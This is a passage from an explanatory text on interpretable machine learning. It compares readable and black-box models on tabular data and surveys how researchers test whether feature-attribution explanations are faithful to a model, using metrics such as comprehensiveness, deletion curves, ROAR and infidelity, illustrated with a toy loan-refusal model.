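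The curves showed the asthma pattern again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that this was again because these patients got earlier and more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk at the science association AAAS, explains that the old rule-based system had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody had noticed those patterns in the 1990s.

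A doctor can delete or redraw a misleading curve in an additive model. This would probably lower the measured AUC, because the patients in the test data had received the same special care. The AUC measures how well the model predicts outcomes with that care, but the hospital needs to know what would happen without it.

### Recent comparisons on tabular data

TabArena is a public benchmark that compares prediction methods on 51 tabular datasets. The task is classification (such as default or no default) in 38 of them and regression (predicting a number) in the other 13. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao et al., 2026) gives the full ranking of 99 methods as of October 2026. The table below shows how far, on average, the best method's error on each dataset was below the listed method's error, so lower values are better. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern relative of the pneumonia model.

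| Method | All datasets | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 16.7% | 19.0% | 10.2% |
| EBM (readable curves) | 20.6% | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Random forest | 22.7% | 25.0% | 15.9% |
| Linear model | 33.8% | 32.1% | 38.7% |

These are differences in relative error, which look larger than differences in accuracy. A model with an AUC of 0.90 is 0.10 short of a perfect score, and cutting that gap by 20% raises the AUC to 0.92.

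The loss of accuracy compared with boosted trees is modest if the EBM counts as simple, especially in classification, but large if only linear models do. Both kinds of model are well behind the new tabular foundation models, neural networks that learn from a huge number of other tables, usually artificial ones, and then take the bank's past loans as input. This gap has grown quickly. In the original *TabArena* (2025) results, the EBM stood at 14.4% and the top-ranked method at 6.4%. Rudin wrote in July 2025 that complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems and could not. That now looks too strong for tabular data in general, although an average over 51 datasets doesn't show how much of the gain came from the noisiest ones.

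Averages also hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common classes equal weight. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost's boosted trees scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored only 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, but a single decision tree scored 0.932. Someone who tried only logistic regression on the second dataset would have concluded that the problem required a black box.

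It is hard to know in advance which readable model to try. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared sixteen interpretable methods, and no black boxes, on 216 datasets. In regression, EBMs and a method that searches for formulas usually performed best. In classification, there was no stable ranking, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would win. Methods that explicitly search for small models took considerably longer to train.

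Rudin's position therefore seems strongest for noisy classification problems on tabular data with meaningful features, as long as additive models count as simple. It is weaker for regression and for any use where the gains from foundation models matter. In the *Minnesota Law Review*, Babic and Cohen (2023) share Rudin's distrust of explanations for black boxes but think that an interpretable model may be less accurate in medicine and elsewhere. They would rather face that loss of accuracy openly than rely on explanations they regard as fool's gold.

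### Are the simple models easier to understand?

The trade-off assumes that simple models, even if less accurate, are easier to understand. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested both accuracy and ease of understanding on two public tasks, predicting which Portuguese pupils would fail and which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000.

The best black box had an accuracy of 0.89 on each task, and the best readable model 0.88. A dummy model that ignored every feature scored 0.77 for the pupils and 0.75 for the houses, so there was little room for differences. Bell and colleagues also measured precision among the top 25% of cases, because they assumed that schools could tutor only a quarter of the pupils and assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses. For the pupils, the best black box and the best readable model tied at 0.77.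 For the houses, the best black box scored 0.85 and the best readable model 0.78, a difference of nearly 380 correct choices among the roughly 5,400 houses that assessors could inspect.

To study understanding, Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in school education and 168 in property. Each participant saw one readable model (a decision tree or linear regression) and one black box (a random forest, with or without SHAP). They predicted the model's output for one pupil or house and named the model's most important feature overall. Participants' performance did not differ significantly between black boxes and readable models on either task, and they rated the readable models as more confusing. Many who saw a tree picked the feature at the top, whether or not it was the most important.

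This supports Lipton's point that no type of model is inherently readable. However, participants made only one prediction per model, and everyone saw a list of the most important features, even for the black boxes. Some also thought the question about importance referred to the individual case. The study did not test whether people could find a hidden flaw like the asthma pattern, and finding such flaws is a main reason for wanting a readable model.

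### Images and language

Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate work on images and language, and attributes this to the lack of noise in the data. The correct label for a photograph of a chair is always "chair", so extra complexity can keep improving accuracy. Some image networks classify a picture by comparing it with known cases, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that they can be as accurate as unrestricted networks. But these models are only partly readable, since a neural network still does the comparing.

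In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI directly measured the trade-off between accuracy and transparency for language. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, so that each neuron would have few connections and be easier to follow. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

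They then took 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its error below a fixed limit. The part that remains is called a *circuit*. They measured interpretability by the average number of connections in these circuits, and capability by how well the whole model predicted code.

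Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model of equal capability. Among models of the same total size, making the weights sparser produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed produced smaller circuits and better predictions.

The quotation mark circuit has only nine connections. One part detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and a later part copies that type to the end. A different circuit counts nested brackets by averaging over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute this average and predicted that the model would then choose the wrong bracket. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. As in the pneumonia example, reading the more transparent model exposed the shared fault.

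Each circuit took a researcher about a day to interpret. Circuit size is also only a proxy for whether a person can understand the circuit. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar capability. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* suggests that larger models could be both capable and interpretable, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

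Later work has refined the method more than it has scaled it up. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have an understandable role on their own, far more than in ordinary models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model with only five layers, trained on simple stories. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still described it as a challenge to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

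## How is an explanation checked against the model it describes?

If an explanation looks strange, either the explanation or the model could be at fault, and Dembinsky and colleagues point out that people cannot reliably tell which by looking at the explanation. Researchers therefore test by experiment whether an explanation is faithful to the model. They change the features that the explanation names, run the model again and check whether the output changes. If a bank says that debt led it to refuse an application, removing the debt from the application should make refusal less likely.

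There are many versions of this test, and a toy model makes it easier to compare them. Suppose the bank gives each applicant a refusal score and refuses anyone above 0.5. The score depends on three yes-or-no features:

- **A:** the credit bureau's file shows a missed payment.
- **B:** the bank's own records show a missed payment.
- **C:** the applicant owes more than £10,000.

The score starts at 0.1. The model adds 0.5 if A or B is present, with nothing extra for both, and 0.3 if C is present. An applicant with all three features scores 0.9. Removing a feature here means changing its "yes" to "no".

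| Features left in the application | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.9 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.9 |
| A and B | 0.6 |
| A only, or B only | 0.6 |
| C only | 0.4 |
| None | 0.1 |

### Removing or keeping the named features

A *rationale* names a set of features as the reasons for an output, without giving them numbers. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures of how faithful a rationale is. If s(x) is the model's score for the full application x, and R is the rationale, then:

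comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency gap = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness tests whether the output depends on the named features, so higher is better. The sufficiency gap tests whether the named features are enough to produce the output, so lower is better. (DeYoung and colleagues just call it "sufficiency", which is confusing for a number that should be low.)

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap |
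|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A and C | 0.3 | 0 |

If the bank can name only one feature, C ranks higher on comprehensiveness and A ranks higher on sufficiency. Removing A changes nothing because B triggers the same penalty. But A alone gives a score of 0.6, enough for a refusal, while C alone gives only 0.4. Both measures are correct about the model, but they test different meanings of "the reason was A".

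*ERASER* is a benchmark of seven text datasets on which people have marked the words that support each answer. Many explanation methods score every word instead of selecting a few, so DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results. The table shows some of their results for a model that judges film reviews. Attention weights are numbers inside the network that control how much it draws on each word.

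| Source of the word scores | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap | Agreement with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Random numbers | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

Attention weights agreed much better than LIME with the words people had marked, but LIME did better on both tests of faithfulness. LIME may have had an advantage on these tests because it builds its explanations by removing words and recording the effect, which is close to how the tests work.

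The table includes a row for random numbers as a comparison because the raw values depend heavily on the model. On reports of clinical trials, where the model predicted poorly, attention weights had a comprehensiveness of −0.002 and random numbers had −0.001. A negative value means that the model became more confident in its prediction after the words that supposedly led to it were removed.

### Deletion and insertion curves

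When an explanation ranks all the features, a tester can remove them one by one, starting with the most important, and plot the score after each step. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, call the area under this curve the *deletion* score. It tests whether the output depends most on the features at the top of the ranking. If it does, the curve drops early and the area is small. *Insertion* starts from an empty or blurred input and adds the features back in the same order. It tests whether the top features can restore the output by themselves, so a large area is better. As formulas, where k is the number of features removed or added so far:

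deletion = area under s(x without the top k features), against the share removed

insertion = area under s(the top k features alone), against the share added

For the applicant with all three features, three rankings give these results:

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.57 |
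| A, C, B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.67 |
| C, A, B | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.60 |

The ranking A, C, B scores best of the three on insertion and worst on deletion. B adds nothing once A is present, so a ranking does better on insertion if it puts B last. In deletion, removing A has no effect until B is removed too.

Several other measures are variations on these. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write eight of them in a common notation. The *area over the perturbation curve* averages the drop from the original score at each step, s(x) − s(x without the top k features), so it rewards mostly the same rankings as deletion. The *prediction gap* adds random noise to features instead of removing them and averages the size of the change, |s(x) − s(x′)|, where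 x′ is the noisy input. The gap should be large when the noise is added to the top-ranked features and small when it is added to the rest.

### Do the numbers predict the change?

A feature attribution gives each feature a number as well as a rank, so a tester can also check whether the numbers match the changes in the output. SHAP averages each feature's effect over all orders of adding the features. Starting from someone with none of the three features, it gives this applicant 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.3 for C. A and B split the 0.5 evenly because whichever is added first gets all of it, and each comes before the other in half the orders. A *debt-only* attribution, by comparison, gives 0 to A and B and 0.3 to C.

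Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define *faithfulness correlation*. The tester picks a set size, removes different sets S of that size and calculates:

faithfulness correlation = corr( sum of φᵢ over the features in S, s(x) − s(x without S) )

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. The measure tests whether feature sets with larger total attributions cause larger drops, and a perfect score is 1.

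When the tester removes one feature at a time, the drops are 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.3 for C. Both attributions get a perfect correlation of 1, even though SHAP's values for A and B are 0.25 rather than 0. Correlation doesn't reflect this kind of error because it only measures whether the two sets of numbers rise and fall together. When the tester removes two features at a time, the drop is 0.5 for A and B together and 0.3 for either of the other pairs. SHAP's values add up to 0.5 for A and B and to 0.55 for each of the other pairs, so its correlation is −1, the worst possible. The debt-only attribution also gets −1. Swings this large would be unusual with more features, but a faithfulness correlation is still hard to interpret without knowing how many features were removed at a time. A model with many features also has too many sets of features to test them all, so the tester has to use a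 sample.

*Infidelity*, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, does penalise errors of scale:

infidelity = average of ( sum of Iᵢφᵢ − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

I is a change to the input, which the tester draws at random from a chosen distribution. For yes-or-no features, the sum of Iᵢφᵢ is the total attribution of the removed features. Infidelity therefore tests whether the attributions predict how far the model's score will fall when those features are removed, and the best infidelity is 0.

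| Removed | Actual drop | SHAP's prediction | Debt-only prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A, B and C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If the tester removes one feature at a time, the debt-only attribution has an infidelity of 0 and SHAP has 0.042. If the tester removes all three features together, SHAP has 0 and the debt-only attribution has 0.25.

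Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that several well-known methods each achieve the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of changes to the input. The method that records each drop in the output scores best when features are removed one at a time, the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each feature) scores best when the changes are tiny, and SHAP scores best when sets of features of different sizes are given particular weights. A method can therefore come out ahead in a comparison because the tester happened to choose changes that suit it.

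### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to all these measures is that removing features creates inputs unlike any the model saw in training. A missed payment would usually appear in both the bureau's file and the bank's records, so hardly any real application would have A without B. One model might add the 0.5 for A, a second for B, a third for either, and a fourth only for both together. All four would give the same score to every applicant whose two files agree, but the comprehensiveness of naming A would be 0.5 for the first and fourth models and 0 for the second and third.

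If the model is a simple formula, that difference in score reflects how the model works. The difference is harder to interpret for a neural network, because its output for an applicant with A but not B may be an accident of training. A drop in the score may show only that the input was unusual.

This problem is worse for images because there is no obvious way to remove a pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon, so they start insertion from a blurred copy of the picture. For deletion, they paint over the pixels with a constant value, since a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred patch contained. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts from the real image, whereas the paper's version of insertion starts from a completely black one. The paper also found that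 maps with a few sharp peaks tend to do better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion.

#### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unfamiliar inputs affect a network's accuracy. Their image classifier was right on 76.7% of ordinary test photographs, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the useful information, and the original network had failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

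They proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of them) with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall in accuracy means a better attribution.

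On three large image datasets, three popular methods, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, did no better than a random choice of pixels, and often did worse. They also did no better than a filter that finds edges in the image without using a model. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, while Guided Backprop traces the output back through the network and discards negative signals. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of an attribution, did far better than random.

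Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets. Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new network is not the one that the attribution describes. If the bank deleted A from every application and retrained, the new model could use B instead, and its accuracy would hardly change. A would then appear unimportant under ROAR, even if the original model had relied on A alone. Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem and remove features in stages, so accuracy should fall sharply once the last copy of the duplicated information is gone.

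An explanation can score well on ROAR even if it contains no information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, proved this with a two-feature example in which one feature determines the correct answer. An attribution that always names that feature scores better than one that correctly reports which feature the model uses. This happens because ROAR measures whether an attribution finds the features that are informative in the data, which may not be the ones the model uses.

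#### More realistic replacements

Removed pixels can also reveal the answer through their shape. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that decides whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole where the object was. A retrained network can then get the answer from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score.

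Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), replaces each removed pixel with a value estimated from the surrounding pixels, plus some noise, so that a network cannot easily detect the removal. They report that retraining the network then makes little difference to the results. Skipping retraining reduces computation by up to 99% and allows the test to use the original model. The rankings of explanation methods also depend less on whether the tester removes the most or the least important pixels first.

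The drawback is that the result now depends on how the tester fills in the removed values. This is especially difficult for the bank because a table has no surrounding pixels, so a realistic replacement for A would have to come from the applicant's other features. But B almost always accompanies A, so a good estimate would restore A and the test would remove nothing.

ROAD also doesn't fully remove the effect of shape. Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps without using the model or the image. Blurring cannot add information about the model, so it should not improve a measure of faithfulness. Yet a standard blur improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD.

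The likely reason is that removing a solid patch destroys more information than removing scattered pixels. On a dataset of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed a random half of the pixels and retrained the network, which still reached 71% accuracy. When they instead removed one random rectangle covering half the picture, it reached only 28%. This casts doubt on Hooker and colleagues' ranking of methods. They noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed pixels spread across the image, so some of the winners' lead may come from the shape of what they removed.

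Researchers still use ROAD. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applies it to three image classifiers, and the scores vary by no more than 0.003 between repeated runs. This shows that the measure is repeatable, but it doesn't rule out a consistent bias towards blurry maps. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the maps' smoothness alongside the scores.

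A newer correction, *F-Fidelity* (2025) by Zheng and colleagues, trains the model a little further on inputs with random parts missing, so that gaps are no longer unfamiliar. It then removes only limited random parts of the input during the test. Because the gaps in training are random, the model cannot learn to infer the answer from them, as it can in ROAR. This takes much less computation than retraining for every explanation method, but it again tests a slightly different model from the one in use.

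### Tests with a known answer

Another approach is to build a test case in which the tester already knows which features matter. Hooker and colleagues did this to check ROAR itself. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which were related to the answer, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst ranking look good. When they retrained it, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all 12 useless features and started on the four that mattered.

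Knowing which features in the data are useful doesn't show which ones a model uses, because the model may ignore a useful feature or learn to use a useless one. It is safer to test explanations on a model that people can read. Ribeiro and colleagues did this when they introduced LIME. They trained small decision trees and weighted sums that used at most ten words for any review, then ran LIME without this information and counted how many of those words it identified. On average, it identified more than 90% of them for both kinds of model on both datasets.

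Such tests do not show whether a method that works on a small, readable model also works on a large network, where people need it. They are also better at detecting false reasons than at checking the number assigned to each feature. If the bank's application form had a feature D that the formula never used, any explanation that attributed the decision to D would be wrong. But knowing the whole formula for A, B and C still does not settle whether A should be assigned 0, 0.25 or 0.5.

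Some models are designed so that only part of the input can influence the answer. In several systems that DeYoung and colleagues tested, one network selects a few passages and a second network receives only those passages to make the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues regard the selected passages as inherently faithful rationales and do not score their faithfulness. This is reasonable for the second network, since it cannot have used text that it never received, but the passages don't explain why the first network selected them.

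### Scrambling the model

An explanation of what a model has learned should change if that learning is destroyed. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the attribution maps after each step with the originals. Separately, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that there was nothing meaningful to learn, and compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

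Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from the later layers of the network. Guided Backprop failed because its maps hardly changed when the later layers became random, even though the network could no longer classify anything. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector. A person could easily mistake such a map for a good explanation because it clearly traces the outline of the object.

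Later critics questioned how much the test proves. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the results came from the choice of tasks. If a picture shows one digit on a black background, a map has little else to highlight, whatever the model's weights are. In 2023, Binder and colleagues pointed out that randomising the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact. Parts of the network that responded strongly to the image still do, and they probably still affect the output, so even a faithful map should keep some of its original appearance. They also showed that uninformative, noisy maps can score well on the test.

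It therefore seems best to treat the test as a minimum requirement. A map that stays exactly the same after the whole network is randomized cannot be explaining what the network learned, but a map that changes could still be wrong. The test also sometimes disagrees with ROAR. On one of Hooker and colleagues' datasets, of bird photographs, versions of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad that used Guided Backprop scored best.

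### Stability and size

Stability and size describe the explanation itself, and neither shows whether it is true of the model. Yeh and colleagues measure stability by *max-sensitivity*, the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by no more than a small distance r:

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Φ(x) is the list of attributions for input x, and the double bars denote distance. A lower value means a more stable explanation. In practice, a program tries random neighbours of x and takes the largest change, so it may miss the worst case.

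Suppose the applicant owes £10,050 and pays back £100. This takes them below the £10,000 limit, so their score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the SHAP value for C falls from 0.3 to 0. If r is £100 and only the debt can vary, the max-sensitivity is 0.3. The explanation is unstable here because the model's score jumps at the limit, and a more stable explanation would have to leave out that jump.

Bhatt and colleagues avoid this by comparing x only with neighbours that get the same output, so this pair would not count against SHAP. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate averaging over nearby inputs often made attributions more stable and, by their infidelity measure, more faithful.

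The simplest measure of size is the number of features in the explanation. But a count treats a feature with 97% of the total attribution the same as one with 1%. Bhatt and colleagues instead use *entropy*, which takes account of how evenly the attribution is spread:

size = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σ|φⱼ|

Here pᵢ is feature i's share of the total attribution, ignoring plus and minus signs. The size is 0 if one feature has the whole attribution and is largest, at ln d, if all d features have equal shares. For example, an attribution that gives 97% to one feature and 1% to each of three others has a size of 0.17, while four equal shares would give 1.39.

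SHAP's attribution for the applicant has a size of 1.09, almost the maximum for three features. The debt-only attribution has a size of 0, so it is as simple as possible. But if the applicant took it as advice and paid off the whole debt, they would still score 0.6 and the bank would refuse them again.

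## Why do faithfulness scores disagree, and which one should be used?

Two explanation methods may give different reasons for the same refused loan. A bank could score both explanations for faithfulness to choose between them, but the metrics can disagree too.

### Methods that give different reasons

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always use several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought raw numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They cared more about whether the methods named the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign.

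Krishna and colleagues defined measures for these concerns. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. *Rank agreement* counts only the shared features that are in the same position in both. Suppose LIME lists debt, income and missed payments as the top three reasons for a refusal, while SHAP lists income, debt and postcode. Their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 0.

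They then compared six methods on several models. For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk categories from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. Agreement was much better in one case, where LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on photographs divided into a few large regions.

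In a separate survey, 25 researchers and engineers looked at pairs of conflicting explanations. They chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and a simple gradient method in only 7%. They often chose a method because of its theory or because it was published recently. The paper also reports that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements by arbitrary rules of thumb or don't know how to resolve them, but this figure comes from only 14 people. Seven had personal rules, five had no solution and two suggested using a metric.

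Many of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. Suppose the applicant in the loan example earns £30,000, which is also the average for all applicants. Income contributes nothing to the refusal if the baseline is the average applicant, but it could be the main reason if the baseline is a typical approved applicant on £45,000. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) notes that changing the baseline can make a relevant feature irrelevant. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a disagreement is informative only if both methods use the same baseline, the same way of removing features and the same range of altered inputs.

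*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree about them. That would reduce some of the bank's confusion, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness. Two methods that remove one feature at a time could agree perfectly about the earlier toy model and both fail to detect the penalty for missed payments, because either record alone is enough to trigger it.

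### Metrics that rank the same explanations differently

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) used 10,000 small photographs to score four attribution methods and an edge detector that ignores the model. When the researchers removed the most important pixels first, either SHAP or a method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient scored best, depending on whether they replaced the removed pixels with the average colour or with random colours.

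They also removed the least important pixels first. With a good explanation, the model's score should then fall slowly. This reversed the ranking of methods, and the edge detector was among the best. It probably did well because it gives low importance to large areas of plain colour, and painting over those areas removes little information.

Tomsett and colleagues also borrowed a statistic from psychological testing, Krippendorff's alpha. They treated each photograph as an examiner who ranks the explanation methods, and calculated how well the examiners agreed:

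alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means every photograph produces the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are no more consistent than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, so a method's average score gave little idea of whether it would explain the next photograph best. The study used only one network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it only as a demonstration that metrics can be unreliable.

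*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering 13 explanation methods, 17 metrics, four models and eight datasets. The models classify documents, extract information from them and answer questions about them. The table shows how closely the faithfulness metrics agreed in their rankings.

| Metric | Correlation with other faithfulness metrics |
|---|---|
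| Area over the perturbation curve, faithfulness correlation, sufficiency and two close relatives | Strong with one another |
| Sensitivity-N (infidelity, calculated by replacing random sets of features) | Moderate, about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity correlation (whether features with larger attributions change the output more) | Weak, and with only one other metric |
| Infidelity, calculated by adding random noise | None |
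| Monotonicity (whether the score rises at every step as features are added, least important first) | None |

Monotonicity failed because it gives only 0 or 1, and one small dip in the model's score is enough for a 0, so almost every explanation got one. Infidelity gave almost all the methods nearly identical scores. The formula is probably not the cause, since Sensitivity-N uses the same one with different changes to the input. However, Saifullah and colleagues also calculated Sensitivity-N on whole words and image patches and infidelity on the raw inputs, so either difference could be the cause.

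The strong correlations are encouraging, but they don't contradict the earlier study, because Saifullah and colleagues compared rankings across whole datasets. Such rankings can be stable even if the rankings for single documents are not. The metrics that remove features also used the same replacement values, which probably made them agree more. Occlusion, which scored best on faithfulness, replaces parts of the input with those same values, so it may have had an advantage.

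Two methods that both ranked in the top four for faithfulness still explained the same model differently. For this model, which sorts scanned documents by type, attention weights pointed mainly to the image of the page, while Integrated Gradients pointed mainly to the text.

### Testing the metrics

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) explains why testing a metric is difficult. Checking that a metric is valid requires knowing the true explanation of the model's output, which nobody knows for a large neural network. Reliability is easier to check because the metric only has to behave consistently.

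The MetaQuantus framework tests for two ways a metric could fail. First, the researcher changes the input or the model's weights so slightly that the prediction stays the same, and the metric's score should hardly move. Next, the researcher makes changes large enough to disrupt the model's behaviour, and the score should move clearly. The researcher changes only inputs and models because it is easy to verify how those changes affect the prediction.

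Another test is whether a metric gives faithful explanations better scores than random ones. Chan and colleagues compared metrics this way in 2022, according to Shanklin and colleagues. The test is difficult to apply because the researcher must already have some explanations known to be faithful.

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) describes reliability as necessary for validity, but a reliable metric can still be invalid. For example, the size of an explanation could pass both MetaQuantus tests without measuring faithfulness, because it may hardly change when the input changes slightly and would probably change if someone scrambled the model. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency could also both pass yet disagree about which feature best explains a refusal.

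Failing a test is more informative, and even a simple test can expose a serious mistake. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, score explanations of malnutrition predictions in Madagascar with this formula, where f(x) is the model's output:

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k features)| / |f(x)|

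A score of 1 means that removing the top features leaves the prediction unchanged, but the paper interprets scores near 1 as a sign that the prediction changes noticeably. LIME's top three features for a neural network scored 0.984, which the paper takes as evidence that they are important, even though removing them changed the output by an average of only 1.6%. If the researchers had also scored three random features, those would probably have come close to 1 too and revealed the problem.

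### Three choices in every metric

Shanklin and colleagues ask why metrics would disagree even if they all worked perfectly. They show that eight existing metrics can be described by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the model's score counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The table shows six of the eight.

| Metric | Comparison | Favourable result | Combination |
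|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the named features | Score falls | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the named features | Score stays high | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Remove more and more of the top features | Score falls | Average |
| Insertion | Restore more and more of the top features | Score is high | Average |
| Infidelity | Make random changes | Attributions predict the change in score | Average |
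| Faithfulness correlation | Remove random sets of one size | Sets with larger attributions cause larger falls | Correlation |

These descriptions keep every ranking the original metric would produce. To show how far the rankings can differ, Shanklin and colleagues build a four-feature model and compare three attributions for the same output, which has a score of 20. The best result in each column is in bold.

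| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| Second | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| Third | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first attribution gives each feature exactly the drop in score caused by removing that feature alone, which is what infidelity tests here. The other two metrics depend only on each attribution's top two features. Keeping only the second attribution's top two preserves the output best, and removing the third attribution's top two reduces the score most.

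Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single but incomplete requirement. It requires an explanation to be accurate about the model's behaviour, but an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim. A bank that names debt as the reason for a refusal could be making either the claim tested by comprehensiveness or the claim tested by sufficiency. There is no right metric until the purpose of the explanation determines which claim is meant.

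### Could the metrics be noisy, or measure different concepts?

In the four-feature example, the scores are exact and the rankings still conflict. This is strong evidence against the view that the metrics are imperfect indicators of the same quantity and would agree if measurement improved.

Some of the disagreement in practice does look like noise, though. In Tomsett and colleagues' study, which method ranked best depended on whether the tester replaced removed pixels with grey or with random colours, a choice a bank has no reason to care about. Shanklin and colleagues accept that choices such as the replacement value could be part of the claim in one setting and a detail of measurement in another.

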